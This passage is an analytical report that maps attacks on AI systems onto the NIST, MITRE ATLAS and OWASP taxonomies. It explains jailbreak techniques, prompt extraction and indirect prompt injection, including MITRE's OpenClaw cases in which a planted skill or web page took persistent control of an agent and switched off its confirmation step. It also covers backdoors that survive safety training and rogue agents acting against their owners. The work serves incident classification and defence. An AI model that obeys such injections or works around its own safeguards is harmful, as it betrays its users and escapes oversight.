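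Prompt extraction can also look like a jailbreak. Suppose a developer tells a shop's chatbot to keep its system prompt secret, and a customer gets the chatbot to recite it. This fits the definition of a jailbreak because the customer got past a restriction on outputs. But her goal was to obtain private information, so "prompt extraction" is the more useful label.

Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct attack, but later list jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect prompt injection. They seem to use the word both for an attack by a user and for any wording that defeats a model's restrictions. MITRE's definition is even wider and includes changes to the model's weights, so a record that uses the term should name the taxonomy it follows.

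### How direct prompting attacks work

Some attackers search for hostile text automatically, much as they would search for an evasive image. They look for a string s that, when added to a request r, makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply with an agreement a:

$$\max_{s \in S}\; \log p(a \mid r, s)$$

S is the set of strings the attacker will accept, for example those that look natural enough to pass a filter for gibberish. The opening of the reply matters because the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so a reply that starts by agreeing is more likely to continue that way. An attacker with the model's parameters can use gradients to guide the search, and others can use a substitute model or try random changes. Some strings work with many requests. Some also transfer from public models to private ones, so hiding a model's parameters doesn't necessarily protect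 it.

People who write jailbreaks by hand usually exploit one of two weaknesses. The first, called competing objectives, is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. An attacker can make these aims conflict, for instance by giving the model a role in which refusing would be out of character. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of the model's training. A model may therefore understand a request in a rare language or an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form.

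Attackers can also automate this work by having one model write the attempts and another judge the target's replies. An attack called Crescendo spreads the attempt over several messages, many of which look harmless. The last message alone may not look like an attack, so an incident team should keep the whole conversation.

NIST's taxonomy doesn't give any of these methods its own identifier. As with evasion, the method belongs in a separate field of the record.

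Extracting a system prompt can take very little skill. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used a small, fixed set of queries to recover more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. That figure covers selected combinations and is not a typical success rate. Even so, it seems inconsistent with ATLAS, where MITRE grades system prompt extraction as Feasible, the lowest of its three grades.

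### What an indirect injection can do

Indirect prompt injection can serve any of the three traditional goals. To damage availability, an attacker can tell a chatbot that it isn't allowed to use its search tool, or make it format its answers so that other software can't read them. To damage integrity, they can make it summarise a source wrongly, omit a source or recommend a fraudulent product. To damage privacy, they can make it forward emails. NIST's diagram also links indirect injection to misuse, although the index doesn't.

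The methods used in jailbreaks work here too, along with some that depend on how the text reaches the model. Attackers may hide the text from human readers, or plant a short instruction that sends the model to a second page with a longer one. They can also make an injection spread. For example, an attacker might send an email instructing an assistant to send similar emails to all its owner's contacts, whose assistants would then read them.

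In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. An attacker can plant a document in the collection, and a system called Phantom showed that a single document can serve several goals. Researchers call this attack "knowledge base poisoning", but Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under indirect prompt injection rather than data poisoning. The name is misleading because the document arrives at deployment and doesn't alter the model's parameters. Removing it should therefore normally end the attack, whereas the owner of a poisoned model might have to retrain it.

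The planted document may contain instructions, or only false statements, like the hidden list of skills in the CV. MITRE's entry for RAG poisoning covers both, so anyone recording the attack should note which the document contained.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack, because in both an attacker submits instructions through a channel meant for data. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website may build an SQL command by pasting in a visitor's text, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it.

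In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an argument against the comparison by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He observes that a database handles commands and data differently. Programmers can therefore send the command with a gap for the visitor's text and supply that text separately, so that nothing the visitor types can become a command. This method, called a parameterised query, removes the underlying flaw.

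An LLM has no equivalent. Suppose its prompt joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and a web page. All three affect every token of the reply in the same way, as part of the preceding text. A developer can make attacks harder by putting markers around the web page or training the model to give more weight to the developer's instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens, and training only changes the probabilities of different replies. The developer can't remove the page's influence on the reply either, because then the model couldn't summarise the page.

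David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fix an LLM the same way and should instead limit what it can do. He quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose access to the address book while reading a stranger's message.

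This is a change of emphasis for the NCSC. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C still uses SQL injection as a warning. It peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases without protecting them, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build LLMs into most of their applications.

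Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection explains the cause accurately but is misleading about the fix. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this mistake. They say that current defences give incomplete protection, and suggest designing systems on the assumption that injections will sometimes work. But an analyst who takes the comparison too far could close an incident too early. A record of SQL injection identifies a piece of code that can be fixed to remove the flaw, but a record of prompt injection usually can't, so it should list the tools and data that the model could reach.

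### Which attacks on agents are new

An analyst can decide whether an attack on an agent needs a new class by imagining a model that never follows instructions from an untrusted source. If the attack would fail against that model, it is prompt injection, however serious the consequences. Otherwise, it needs another class.

Some assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and an attacker can use an injection to add a hostile note. This test classifies such poisoned memory as prompt injection, because the imaginary model would never save the note. Unusually, the harm may occur months after the injection, in a conversation that contains no hostile text. The attack resembles a backdoor, except that the model's parameters stay the same. The record should give the dates of both the injection and the harm, and investigators should search the memory as well as the conversation.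 MITRE has a separate entry for instructions that last only until the end of one conversation thread.

A change to an agent's configuration can belong to either group, depending on how the attacker made it. An agent's configuration file may contain its system prompt, tool settings and security controls, and a change to the file affects every agent that shares it. If an injected instruction made the agent edit its own file, the attack is prompt injection. If the attacker broke into the computer and edited the file directly, the attacker did not mislead the model, and NIST's taxonomy has no class for the attack. ATLAS covers both cases under "Modify AI Agent Configuration" (AML.T0081).

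Tampered tools divide in the same way. The email tool that secretly copies every message to an attacker would do so even if the imaginary model were using it, because the fault is in the tool's code. A tool that returns text containing hostile instructions is just another route for indirect prompt injection.

Sending data out through a tool call is an effect rather than a mechanism, and it usually follows an injection. An attacker can also extract data from an ordinary chatbot by making it include an image in its reply whose web address contains private data. When the user's software fetches the image, the attacker's server receives the data. NIST's taxonomy classifies such leaks as privacy compromises whether or not the system is an agent.

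The attacks that need a class outside NIST's taxonomy are mostly conventional software attacks on the parts around the model. The main change for prompt injection is that an agent can reach more, and it may be able to reach more than a list of its tools shows. According to MITRE's entry on tool invocation, an agent that opens a specially made link can cause another installed application to act, even if that application isn't one of the agent's tools.

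### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act on its users' computers without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) investigated four security cases involving it, dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026. The imaginary model separates them quite cleanly:

| Case | Would it work against a model that ignores untrusted instructions? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
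| Control panels open to the internet | Yes | Conventional exposure, followed by direct prompting |
| Add-on with a hidden prompt | No | Indirect prompt injection through the supply chain |
| Link that takes over the computer in one click | Yes | Conventional software attack |
| Web page that turns the agent into a remote-controlled tool | No | Indirect prompt injection with lasting effects |

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet. The researcher could read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for other applications. The researcher then used the chat window to gain full control of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent ran. A better model would have made little difference, because the messages came through the owner's chat window and nothing showed that someone else had typed them.

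The second case concerned a skill, an add-on that extends what OpenClaw can do. Researchers published a skill containing a malicious prompt that could lead the agent to run any code they chose on a user's computer. They also exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Indirect prompt injection is the better class for this attack, with the skill registry recorded as the route. NIST's supply chain heading fits less well because it lists only model poisoning, and the researchers did not alter the model.

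The one-click attack used a malicious web page to send commands to OpenClaw's gateway on the user's own computer. The researcher could change the agent's configuration, turn off the step that asks the user for confirmation, and escape the container. Conscia, an IT security company, reports that OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. Software flaws are ordinarily fixed like this, but David C doubts that prompt injection will be.

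In the last case, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put a prompt injection in a web page. The injection imitated the control markers in OpenClaw's prompts, which led the model to run a script. The script then added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the researchers could keep sending the agent commands from a remote server. The main NIST class is still indirect prompt injection, but ATLAS better shows how one web page led to lasting control.

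MITRE also found that OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and skill output in its memory in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one. This makes it much harder to tell after an incident who supplied the text. If a hostile note in the memory has no recorded source, the analyst may have to record "prompt injection, route unknown".

#### How much the four cases prove

The four cases in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) show what is possible against OpenClaw. Security researchers produced all four, so the cases are weak evidence for Sundar's claim that the team identified techniques that attackers rely on. Four demonstrations can't show which techniques criminals are most likely to use.

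MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table doesn't mark which ones they are. Several techniques in the table are older than the investigation, including context poisoning, altered configurations and credentials in configuration files, which have had ATLAS entries since September 2025. The investigation is therefore stronger evidence that existing categories fit a new agent than that the agent introduced new classes of attack.

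Criminals attacked OpenClaw's users, but the reported campaigns relied heavily on ordinary malware. Conscia reports that one campaign placed 341 malicious skills in the registry, about 12% of the total, mostly to deliver a program that steals data from Apple computers. Trellix, another security company, describes skills that persuaded users to copy a harmful command into their own computers. These skills deceived a person instead of a model, but they and the skill with the hidden prompt are all called "poisoned skills", so a count of poisoned skills is not a count of prompt injections. Trellix also lists injections hidden in emails and documents among the methods attackers were using.

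### Placing OWASP's ten agent risks

OWASP (2025) numbers the risks in its agent list from ASI01 to ASI10. The same questions show that most of them are not classes of attack in NIST's sense:

| Risk | What it describes | Likely class of attack |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijacking | The agent pursues the attacker's aim | Usually direct or indirect prompt injection |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | A harmful use of a legitimate tool | Often prompt injection |
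| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone gains powers through the agent | Prompt injection or conventional |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | A route into the system | Model poisoning, prompt injection or conventional |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | An effect | Prompt injection or conventional |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An injection that lasts | Prompt injection |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | A route from one agent to another | Prompt injection or conventional |
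| ASI08 Cascading failures | How damage spreads | Any, or no attack at all |
| ASI09 Exploitation of trust | A person believes the agent too readily | Deception of a person, perhaps after an injection |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent acts against its owner's wishes | Any, or no attack at all |

The entries overlap, as they do in OWASP's language model list. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* gives the example of a goal hijack that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures that people miss because they trust the agent too much. Straiker sells protection for agents, but the example is reasonable. An organisation that counted each risk separately would report four attacks instead of one. It should count the goal hijack as the attack and list the other three as consequences.

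### How often indirect injection succeeds

The OpenClaw cases show that indirect injection can work, but MITRE doesn't report how many attempts failed. NIST's taxonomy gives no success rates for it either, but cites AgentDojo, a framework for measuring how vulnerable agents are when data returned by their tools contains hostile instructions. Any success rate from such a test applies to a particular combination of model, tools, tasks and defences, so it can change when a developer connects the same model to a new tool.

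The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, an injection that works 1% of the time would have about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 emails. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists an email once may resist every identical copy, while an attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than this estimate. David C expects attackers to need practice, and recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

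The ATLAS grades don't fill this gap, because they don't measure frequency. Release 2026.07 grades direct prompt injection as Realized but indirect injection as only Demonstrated. In the OpenClaw report, however, MITRE grades sending data out through an agent's tools as Realized. These grades are compatible because a tampered tool can leak data without any injection, so a confirmed leak through a tool doesn't prove that indirect prompt injection caused it.

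## Attacks that apply to both kinds, and what changes

NIST's index has 23 distinct identifiers, of which 15 apply to predictive AI and 13 to generative AI. Five apply to both: data poisoning (NISTAML.013), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), membership inference (.033) and supply chain model poisoning (.051).

That fraction doesn't reliably measure how much the two kinds have in common, because small choices change it. Vassilev and colleagues' diagram for generative AI includes model extraction and "increased computation", which closely resembles the predictive class of energy-latency attacks. The generative half of the index omits both. Adding them gives seven shared classes out of 23, or 30%. However, the diagram leaves out membership inference, so comparing only the two diagrams gives six.

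The result also depends on how finely a taxonomy divides attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks into eleven types by technical method, regardless of the target or the attacker's goal. Nine of the types match identifiers in NIST's index. Three of those nine (data poisoning, model poisoning and gathering information about training data) contain at least one shared identifier, so a third of the matched types count as shared, although the attacks are the same.

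NIST has announced that page x contains an error, which could also change the count because that page lists every predictive entry and the generative entries for availability. The notice on the catalogue page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues doesn't describe the error but refers readers to a separate list of planned corrections. Anyone who quotes "5 of 23" should check that list and name the 2025 edition.

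Even a shared identifier doesn't always cover the same goals:

| Class | Headings for predictive AI | Headings for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (.013) | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted poisoning (.024) | Integrity | Integrity |
| Membership inference (.033) | Privacy | Privacy |
| Model poisoning (.051) | Supply chain | Supply chain |

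The taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning under privacy only for generative models, presumably because a chatbot can output people's private details. A backdoor in a spam filter can make it mislabel messages, but the filter has no way to output such details.

### Poisoning

Poisoning works the same way in predictive and generative models. A poisoned spam filter learns to link certain words with a label, and a poisoned LLM learns to link a phrase with the text that follows it in the poisoned documents.

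Attackers can pursue more goals by poisoning an LLM than by poisoning a predictive model. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that plant a word which later works as a jailbreak in any prompt, make a model summarise badly whenever a chosen phrase appears, or make a coding assistant suggest insecure code. If one person plants a jailbreak word and another later uses it, the record needs two entries, one for backdoor poisoning and one for a jailbreak.

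The attack's success is easy to measure for a road-sign reader. A tester can put a yellow square on 100 stop signs and count how many the model calls speed limit signs. For the coding assistant, the tester has to decide what counts as insecure code and then compare the results with an unpoisoned assistant's, because an unpoisoned assistant will also write some insecure code.

The attacker's route to the data also differs. A spammer poisons a filter by sending it email. LLM developers collect text from many websites, and the publisher of a training dataset may supply only a list of web addresses for developers to download from. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if the page does. But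 a hash can't help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher computed it.

#### A share of the data or a number of documents

People usually state the amount of poison as a share of the training set. If N is the number of training examples and the attack needs a fixed share p, the attacker has to supply

$$n = pN$$

examples, so a training set ten times larger makes the attack ten times more work. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of examples, k, its share of the data is k/N. That share shrinks as the training set grows, and collecting more data gives no protection.

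In his slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev puts the share of training data needed to cause failures at about 0.001%. He doesn't give a source in the slides or specify the model or the attacker's goal, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication. The same share can also mean very different amounts of work, depending on the size of the training set. In a set of 100,000 emails, 0.001% is a single email. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens of training text, and 0.001% of that is 110 million tokens, or 110,000 web pages of 1,000 tokens each.

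Whether a share or a number is the better measure probably depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to ruin a model's answers in general has to outweigh the clean examples, so a share makes sense. Kearns and Li's bound, for instance, is a share. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker who flips labels at random may have to do so for a large percentage of the data to damage availability. But they report that subpopulation poisoning, which affects one group of similar inputs, takes only a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the group's size.

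If a backdoor's trigger is rare, hardly any clean documents contain it, so there is little clean data to counteract the poisoned documents, however much other text the developer collects. Attacks on predictive models thus suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed should grow much more slowly than the training set, and might hardly grow at all. Other things could matter for a particular LLM, though, such as how long the planted association survives later training. A record of a poisoning attack should therefore give both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data.

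#### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues give three real cases of poisoning, all in the predictive half of their report. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and took it down within a day because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted many similar versions of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal.

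Tay wrote its own messages, so it was generative by the output rule. It still fits reasonably well with a spam filter and a malware service, because all three kept learning from whatever strangers sent them after release. They were exposed because their developers chose to keep updating them on public input, which a developer can do with either kind of system. A chatbot retrained only on checked data doesn't have Tay's weakness, even if it is far better at generating text.

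The term "data poisoning" also applies regardless of who is in the right. Some artists try to protect their copyright from AI developers by using free tools to alter their pictures. This is data poisoning because the artists deliberately change training data to damage what the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues mention the tools mainly because someone with malicious intent could use them too.

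#### Poisoned models

For predictive AI, researchers have studied model poisoning mostly in federated learning. An attacker who wants to degrade the shared model usually needs to control a large percentage of the participating devices. For a backdoor, durability matters as well as success, because the backdoor tends to fade from the shared model if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly. It lasts longer in the parameters that training uses least.

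The typical attacker of generative AI is a supplier, because few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch and most adapt somebody else's. Researchers have shown that a backdoor in a published model can survive both the customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. They have also built backdoors in image classifiers that survive retraining of the last few layers. But one poisoned LLM can end up in a complaint sorter, a coding assistant and a shop's chatbot, all run by unconnected organisations.

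Customers can't protect themselves by reading the parameters, which Vassilev calls "meaningless to scan" in his slides, because the numbers alone don't show how the model will behave. They have to test the version of the model they will run. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, for example as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can build an LLM that looks harmless at full precision and becomes harmful once compressed. NIST's taxonomy has no class for this attack, but it fits well under model poisoning, with a note of the precision at which the harm appears.

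### Membership inference

A model usually does better on the examples it trained on than on new ones, and membership inference exploits the gap. The simplest version, from Yeom and colleagues, compares the model's loss on a record with a threshold τ:

$$\text{guess "member" if } L(f(x), y) < \tau$$

The attacker sets τ to the average loss on training examples. Suppose a hospital's classifier predicts whether a patient has a disease, and its average training loss is 0.05. For one patient, it gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 99%, so the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. This is below τ, so the attacker guesses that the patient was in the training data. For another patient, it gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 70%, so the loss is about 0.36 and the attacker guesses that she wasn't. If everyone in the training data took part in a study of a rare illness, correctly guessing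 that a patient was in the data reveals medical information about that patient.

An attacker can apply the same test to a text of n tokens by averaging the LLM's loss over them:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Because texts differ greatly in how predictable they are, a single loss threshold mostly separates easy texts from hard ones. A web page containing a common software licence will have a low loss even if the developer never collected it. An internal report full of unusual names may have a high loss even though the model trained on it.

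#### Correcting for difficulty

Sablayrolles and colleagues improved the test by giving each record its own threshold. Shokri and colleagues trained thousands of shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains with and without particular records, to learn what membership looks like. LiRA, an attack by Carlini and colleagues, needs fewer shadow models. The attacker calculates how confident the shadow models are about the record when it was in their training data and when it wasn't, fits a bell curve to each group, and then asks which curve better explains the target's confidence s:

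$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record in training data})}{p(s \mid \text{record not in training data})}$$

A large value of Λ suggests that the record was in the training data. A hard record will have low confidence in both groups, so its difficulty no longer misleads the attacker.

Training shadow models for a spam filter costs very little, since anyone can train a hundred small filters. For an LLM, each shadow model would be another LLM trained on trillions of tokens, and practically no outsider could pay for even one. Attackers are left with cheaper tests that account less well for how hard each example is to predict. Most of the attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe were developed against classifiers, so their success there is a poor guide to LLMs. An attack's failure on an LLM is also hard to interpret, because the model may leak little about its training data or the attacker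 may have been unable to afford the better test.

For generative models, it's also less clear what "in the training data" means. Researchers define an attack's success with a game in which somebody secretly decides whether to include a record, trains the model and asks the attacker to guess whether the record was included. This works for a patient's record because leaving it out also leaves out the patient's information. But if a news article is left out and twenty other websites quote most of it, the model may still have learned the text. An attacker who then guesses "member" is counted as wrong, even if the model did learn the text.

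#### Why accuracy is a poor score

An attack that is right most of the time can still be unreliable for identifying people who were in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. The attack correctly flags half of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. That is 50 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the people it flags were in the training data.

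Researchers therefore measure an attack's success rate when very few false alarms are allowed. Vassilev and colleagues report that, by this standard, the threshold test, which needs little computation, performs about as well as Shokri and colleagues' shadow models, which need a lot. The calculation matters even more for an LLM, because an attacker who tests random web pages from a very large collection probably won't know what proportion of them are members, and it could be any proportion. A record of a membership inference attack on either kind of system should give both the false alarm rate and the success rate.

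### Three kinds of extraction

"Extraction" covers copying a classifier, recovering part of an LLM, and recovering an LLM's training text. The first two reveal something about the model, while the third reveals other people's data.

#### Copying a classifier

Some classifiers give themselves away through simple algebra. Suppose a spam filter uses logistic regression and returns the probability p that a message is spam. Then

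$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

where x_i is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if not, and w_i is the weight of that word. An empty message reveals b. If the filter gives it a 20% probability, b is ln 0.25, or −1.39. If a message with only the word "watches" gets 90%, the left side is ln 9, or 2.20, so the weight of "watches" is 3.59. A filter with 1,000 words gives up every parameter in 1,001 queries.

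Neural networks are harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Jagielski and colleagues showing that exact extraction is impossible. Part of the reason is that swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the answers, so no query can tell the two versions apart. Jagielski and colleagues also showed that building a copy that only gives the same answers is computationally intractable in the worst case. Attackers have still extracted useful copies of particular models by using algebra, choosing queries cleverly, or measuring the hardware.

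Extracting a model through its hardware fits awkwardly in NIST's taxonomy. Researchers have recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic signals of the device running them, and larger ones with Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. NIST's diagram connects model extraction with query access, but these attackers need to be near the machine or share it. Kiribuchi and colleagues give Rowhammer its own type and match it to NISTAML.031, the identifier for model extraction, so a record with that identifier should state how the attacker got the information.

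The usual measure of success in copying a model is how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs. Attackers usually want the copy for a further purpose, such as using a good one as the substitute model in an evasion attack.

#### Recovering part of an LLM

An attacker can learn secret details of an LLM without copying the whole model. Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to commercial LLMs to recover their final layer, up to certain symmetries, and the width of their hidden layers, which the companies had not published.

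Linear algebra explains why the final layer is exposed. The model turns its internal state h, a list of d numbers, into a score for each possible next token by multiplying it by a matrix W:

$$z = Wh$$

An LLM might have 50,000 possible tokens and a width of 4,096. Each reply then comes from a list of 50,000 scores, but those scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways, so someone who collected enough complete lists could work out the width by counting them. The symmetries arise because W and h can change together without affecting the scores. For any invertible matrix A,

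$$Wh = (WA)(A^{-1}h)$$

so the attacker can't tell W from WA.

In an LLM with 7 billion parameters, a final layer of this size would hold about 205 million of them, or 3%. The attacker has recovered one component, which may be commercially valuable, but still can't run the model. A score for "agreement with the original" would therefore be meaningless, and the record should name the recovered component instead.

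Depending on its settings, a service may return scores for several possible tokens or let customers adjust those scores, or it may return only text. Vassilev and colleagues note that restricting these features can make some attacks less effective, though honest customers may want the features.

#### Recovering training text

Classifiers and LLMs both memorise some of their training data. According to results that Vassilev and colleagues cite, even careful developers can't always prevent this without losing accuracy. Feldman showed that a model has to memorise some training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data. Brown and colleagues constructed tasks, including a next-symbol prediction task, that no model can do accurately without memorising.

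A classifier that has memorised a training example outputs only labels and scores, so an attacker has to reconstruct the example from those or from the model's parameters. An LLM can output the memorised text itself. In an attack on GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with many different openings and used membership inference to pick out the outputs that came from its training data. This suggests that membership tests can be useful even when they are too weak to show that a particular passage was in the training data. If an attacker can generate thousands of passages and needs only a few memorised ones, the test only has to rank memorised ones near the top.

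Extraction works much better when the attacker already knows more of the original and can include it in the prompt. Larger models also tend to reproduce more. Researchers have recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles by starting with a single sentence and feeding each reply back to the model. But a test that supplies nine-tenths of a document and recovers the rest is better evidence of memorisation than of a practical leak, because the attacker already had most of the document.

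Text extracted from a model may also be false. Vassilev and colleagues report that some LLMs revealed information such as email addresses more than 8% of the time but sometimes attributed it to the wrong person. Model inversion of a face classifier is inexact too, but the blurred face it produces is visibly an approximation, whereas an invented email address looks real.

Theft of training text is easy to misfile in NIST's index because the generative half lists "training data attacks" (NISTAML.037) under privacy, while the body of the report uses that identifier for attacks during training, chiefly poisoning. The report covers leaked training text under "data extraction" (.038), in a section that also covers stolen prompts and extracted model parameters. The best record for stolen training text is therefore .038 with the words "training text" beside it. For a stolen LLM component, .031 is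 clearer, even though only the predictive half of the index lists it.

### Making a model slow or expensive

Many classifiers do nearly the same calculations for every input of a given size, which limits how much an attacker can slow them down or increase their energy use. However, certain hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and some models stop early when their confidence is high. An input that produces few zeros or keeps confidence low removes those savings. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have built energy-latency attacks for many vision and language tasks with only black-box access to the model.

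An LLM's work grows with the length of its reply. If it takes t₀ seconds to read a prompt and t₁ seconds to produce each token, a reply of n tokens takes roughly

$$T = t_0 + n t_1$$

A shop's chatbot might typically answer in 200 tokens and have a limit of 4,000. A customer who gets it to fill the limit increases the writing time twentyfold, without gradients or any knowledge of the model. The developer's limit on n caps the damage for any prompt.

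The attack can add more tokens on a reasoning model, an LLM that writes out intermediate working before it answers, because the developer has to allow long working for hard questions. If the limit is 40,000 tokens and an ordinary question needs 400, the possible increase is a hundredfold. The final answer may still be short and correct, so somebody who checks only the answers won't notice anything wrong. The number of tokens is the better measure of success, preferably compared with the number for similar harmless questions. Even then, an unusual number doesn't prove an attack, since a customer may want a difficult calculation.

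An agent can multiply the number of tokens further, because it may call the model many times for one task. A limit of 4,000 tokens per reply still allows up to 2 million tokens if the agent can generate 500 replies.

A third party can cause the same harm by injecting even a very short instruction. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, which shows that the method works but not that anyone has used it against a real service. The index has no generative entry for increased computation, so the analyst has to classify the attack by who supplied the text. If the user did, it falls under availability as NISTAML.018. If a third party did, it is NISTAML.015, with NISTAML.017 from the body of the report for the time-consuming task.

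NIST defines an availability attack in terms of disrupting other people's access to the system. A costly prompt may not do this if the service has plenty of spare capacity, because everyone else still gets their answers on time and the owner just gets a larger bill. "Availability" is still the nearest heading, but anyone recording the attack should specify whether it caused delay, cost or both.

### Whether a generative model can be evaded

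NIST's announcement lists evasion as an attack on generative AI, but the index doesn't. Behind this mismatch is a disagreement about what evasion requires.

An attacker can change a generative model's inputs at deployment, but whether its output can be judged wrong depends on the task. Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so slightly that they sounded almost the same, yet a speech recognition model transcribed them as any text the attackers chose. The model produced open-ended text, but each recording had a correct transcription to check that text against. Vassilev and colleagues include this attack in their section on evasion.

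The same section describes an attack in which a user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot provides harmful information it would have refused to give if the user had typed the word normally. This is a jailbreak under NIST's definition, but Vassilev and colleagues treat it as evasion of a text model. They argue that the two prompts mean the same thing and the model should have treated them alike. The body of the report therefore includes examples of evasion against generative models, even though the index has no entry for them.

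#### Altered images

Many LLMs now accept images as well as text, so attackers can use gradients directly to find small pixel changes, as they do with image classifiers.

Suppose an insurer uses a generative model to describe the damage in customers' photographs of their cars. A customer changes the pixels of one photograph imperceptibly, and the model describes a scratched door as a crushed one. This is evasion because a correct description existed and the model gave a wrong one, although the index does not classify it that way. The record should use NISTAML.022 and note that the target was generative.

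If the customer instead puts a readable note in the photograph telling the model to report severe damage, the attack is indirect prompt injection, because the model follows an instruction in the image. If somebody uploads an altered picture to a chatbot so that it answers a question it would normally refuse, the attack is a jailbreak. The attacker changes a picture in all these cases, so an analyst who recorded only "adversarial image" would not distinguish them.

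The evidence that Vassilev and colleagues review is mixed on whether a model that takes both pictures and text is harder to fool. Some studies found a degree of resistance, but others found that altering only the picture or only the text was enough to fool the model across a wide range of tasks. Researchers have also built efficient attacks on several kinds of input at once. A model could check the picture against the text, but training on unaltered data doesn't appear to teach it to do so.

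Adversarial training becomes more expensive too. A model with one kind of input needs altered examples of that kind. With m kinds, an attacker can alter any combination of them, and there are

$$2^m - 1$$

combinations. A model that accepts text, pictures and sound therefore has seven to cover, before anyone considers how large each change might be.

#### Optimised text

Automated searches for jailbreaks developed from attacks on text classifiers. One such attack, HotFlip, uses the gradient to estimate which small substitution in a text would most change the model's answer. Later researchers adapted this approach to search for strings that jailbreak an LLM. Some of these strings work with many requests, just as some pixel patterns used in evasion attacks work on most images.

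However, the limit on how much an attacker can change an image doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak prompt has no correct label to preserve, so the attacker can add as much text as the model accepts.

With LLMs, there is also a gap between what the search optimizes and what the attacker wants. When the target is a classifier, the search raises the score of a wrong label, which is the attacker's goal. For an LLM, it raises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request, but the rest of the reply may be useless. Judging whether the attack worked therefore requires reading the reply. At scale, another model usually does this, and it can make mistakes.

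This makes success rates hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on evasion and poisoning routinely can't be compared because studies use different assumptions and methods. For jailbreaks, they list six sets of test cases. Two studies may differ in which requests they test, how many attempts they allow and how they judge whether a response is harmful, so an attack with a 40% success rate in one could easily be stronger than an attack with a 60% success rate in the other. Robust accuracy for image classifiers has its own limitations, but researchers agree on what a correct label is.

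For classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no attack up to a certain size will work. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, no change to the image below a certain ℓ2 size can alter the result. It isn't obvious how to apply this to a chatbot, because a thousand slightly different prompts might produce a thousand different letters to a landlord, with no most common one. The defender could label each letter "harmful" or "harmless" and count the labels, but the proof would then cover only the labelling.

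### What comes from the model and what from its deployment

One way to find the source of a difference is to keep the model and change the system around it. For example, the LLM that sorts complaints into "urgent" and "not urgent" could be the same model that runs a chatbot, but with software that rejects every other answer.

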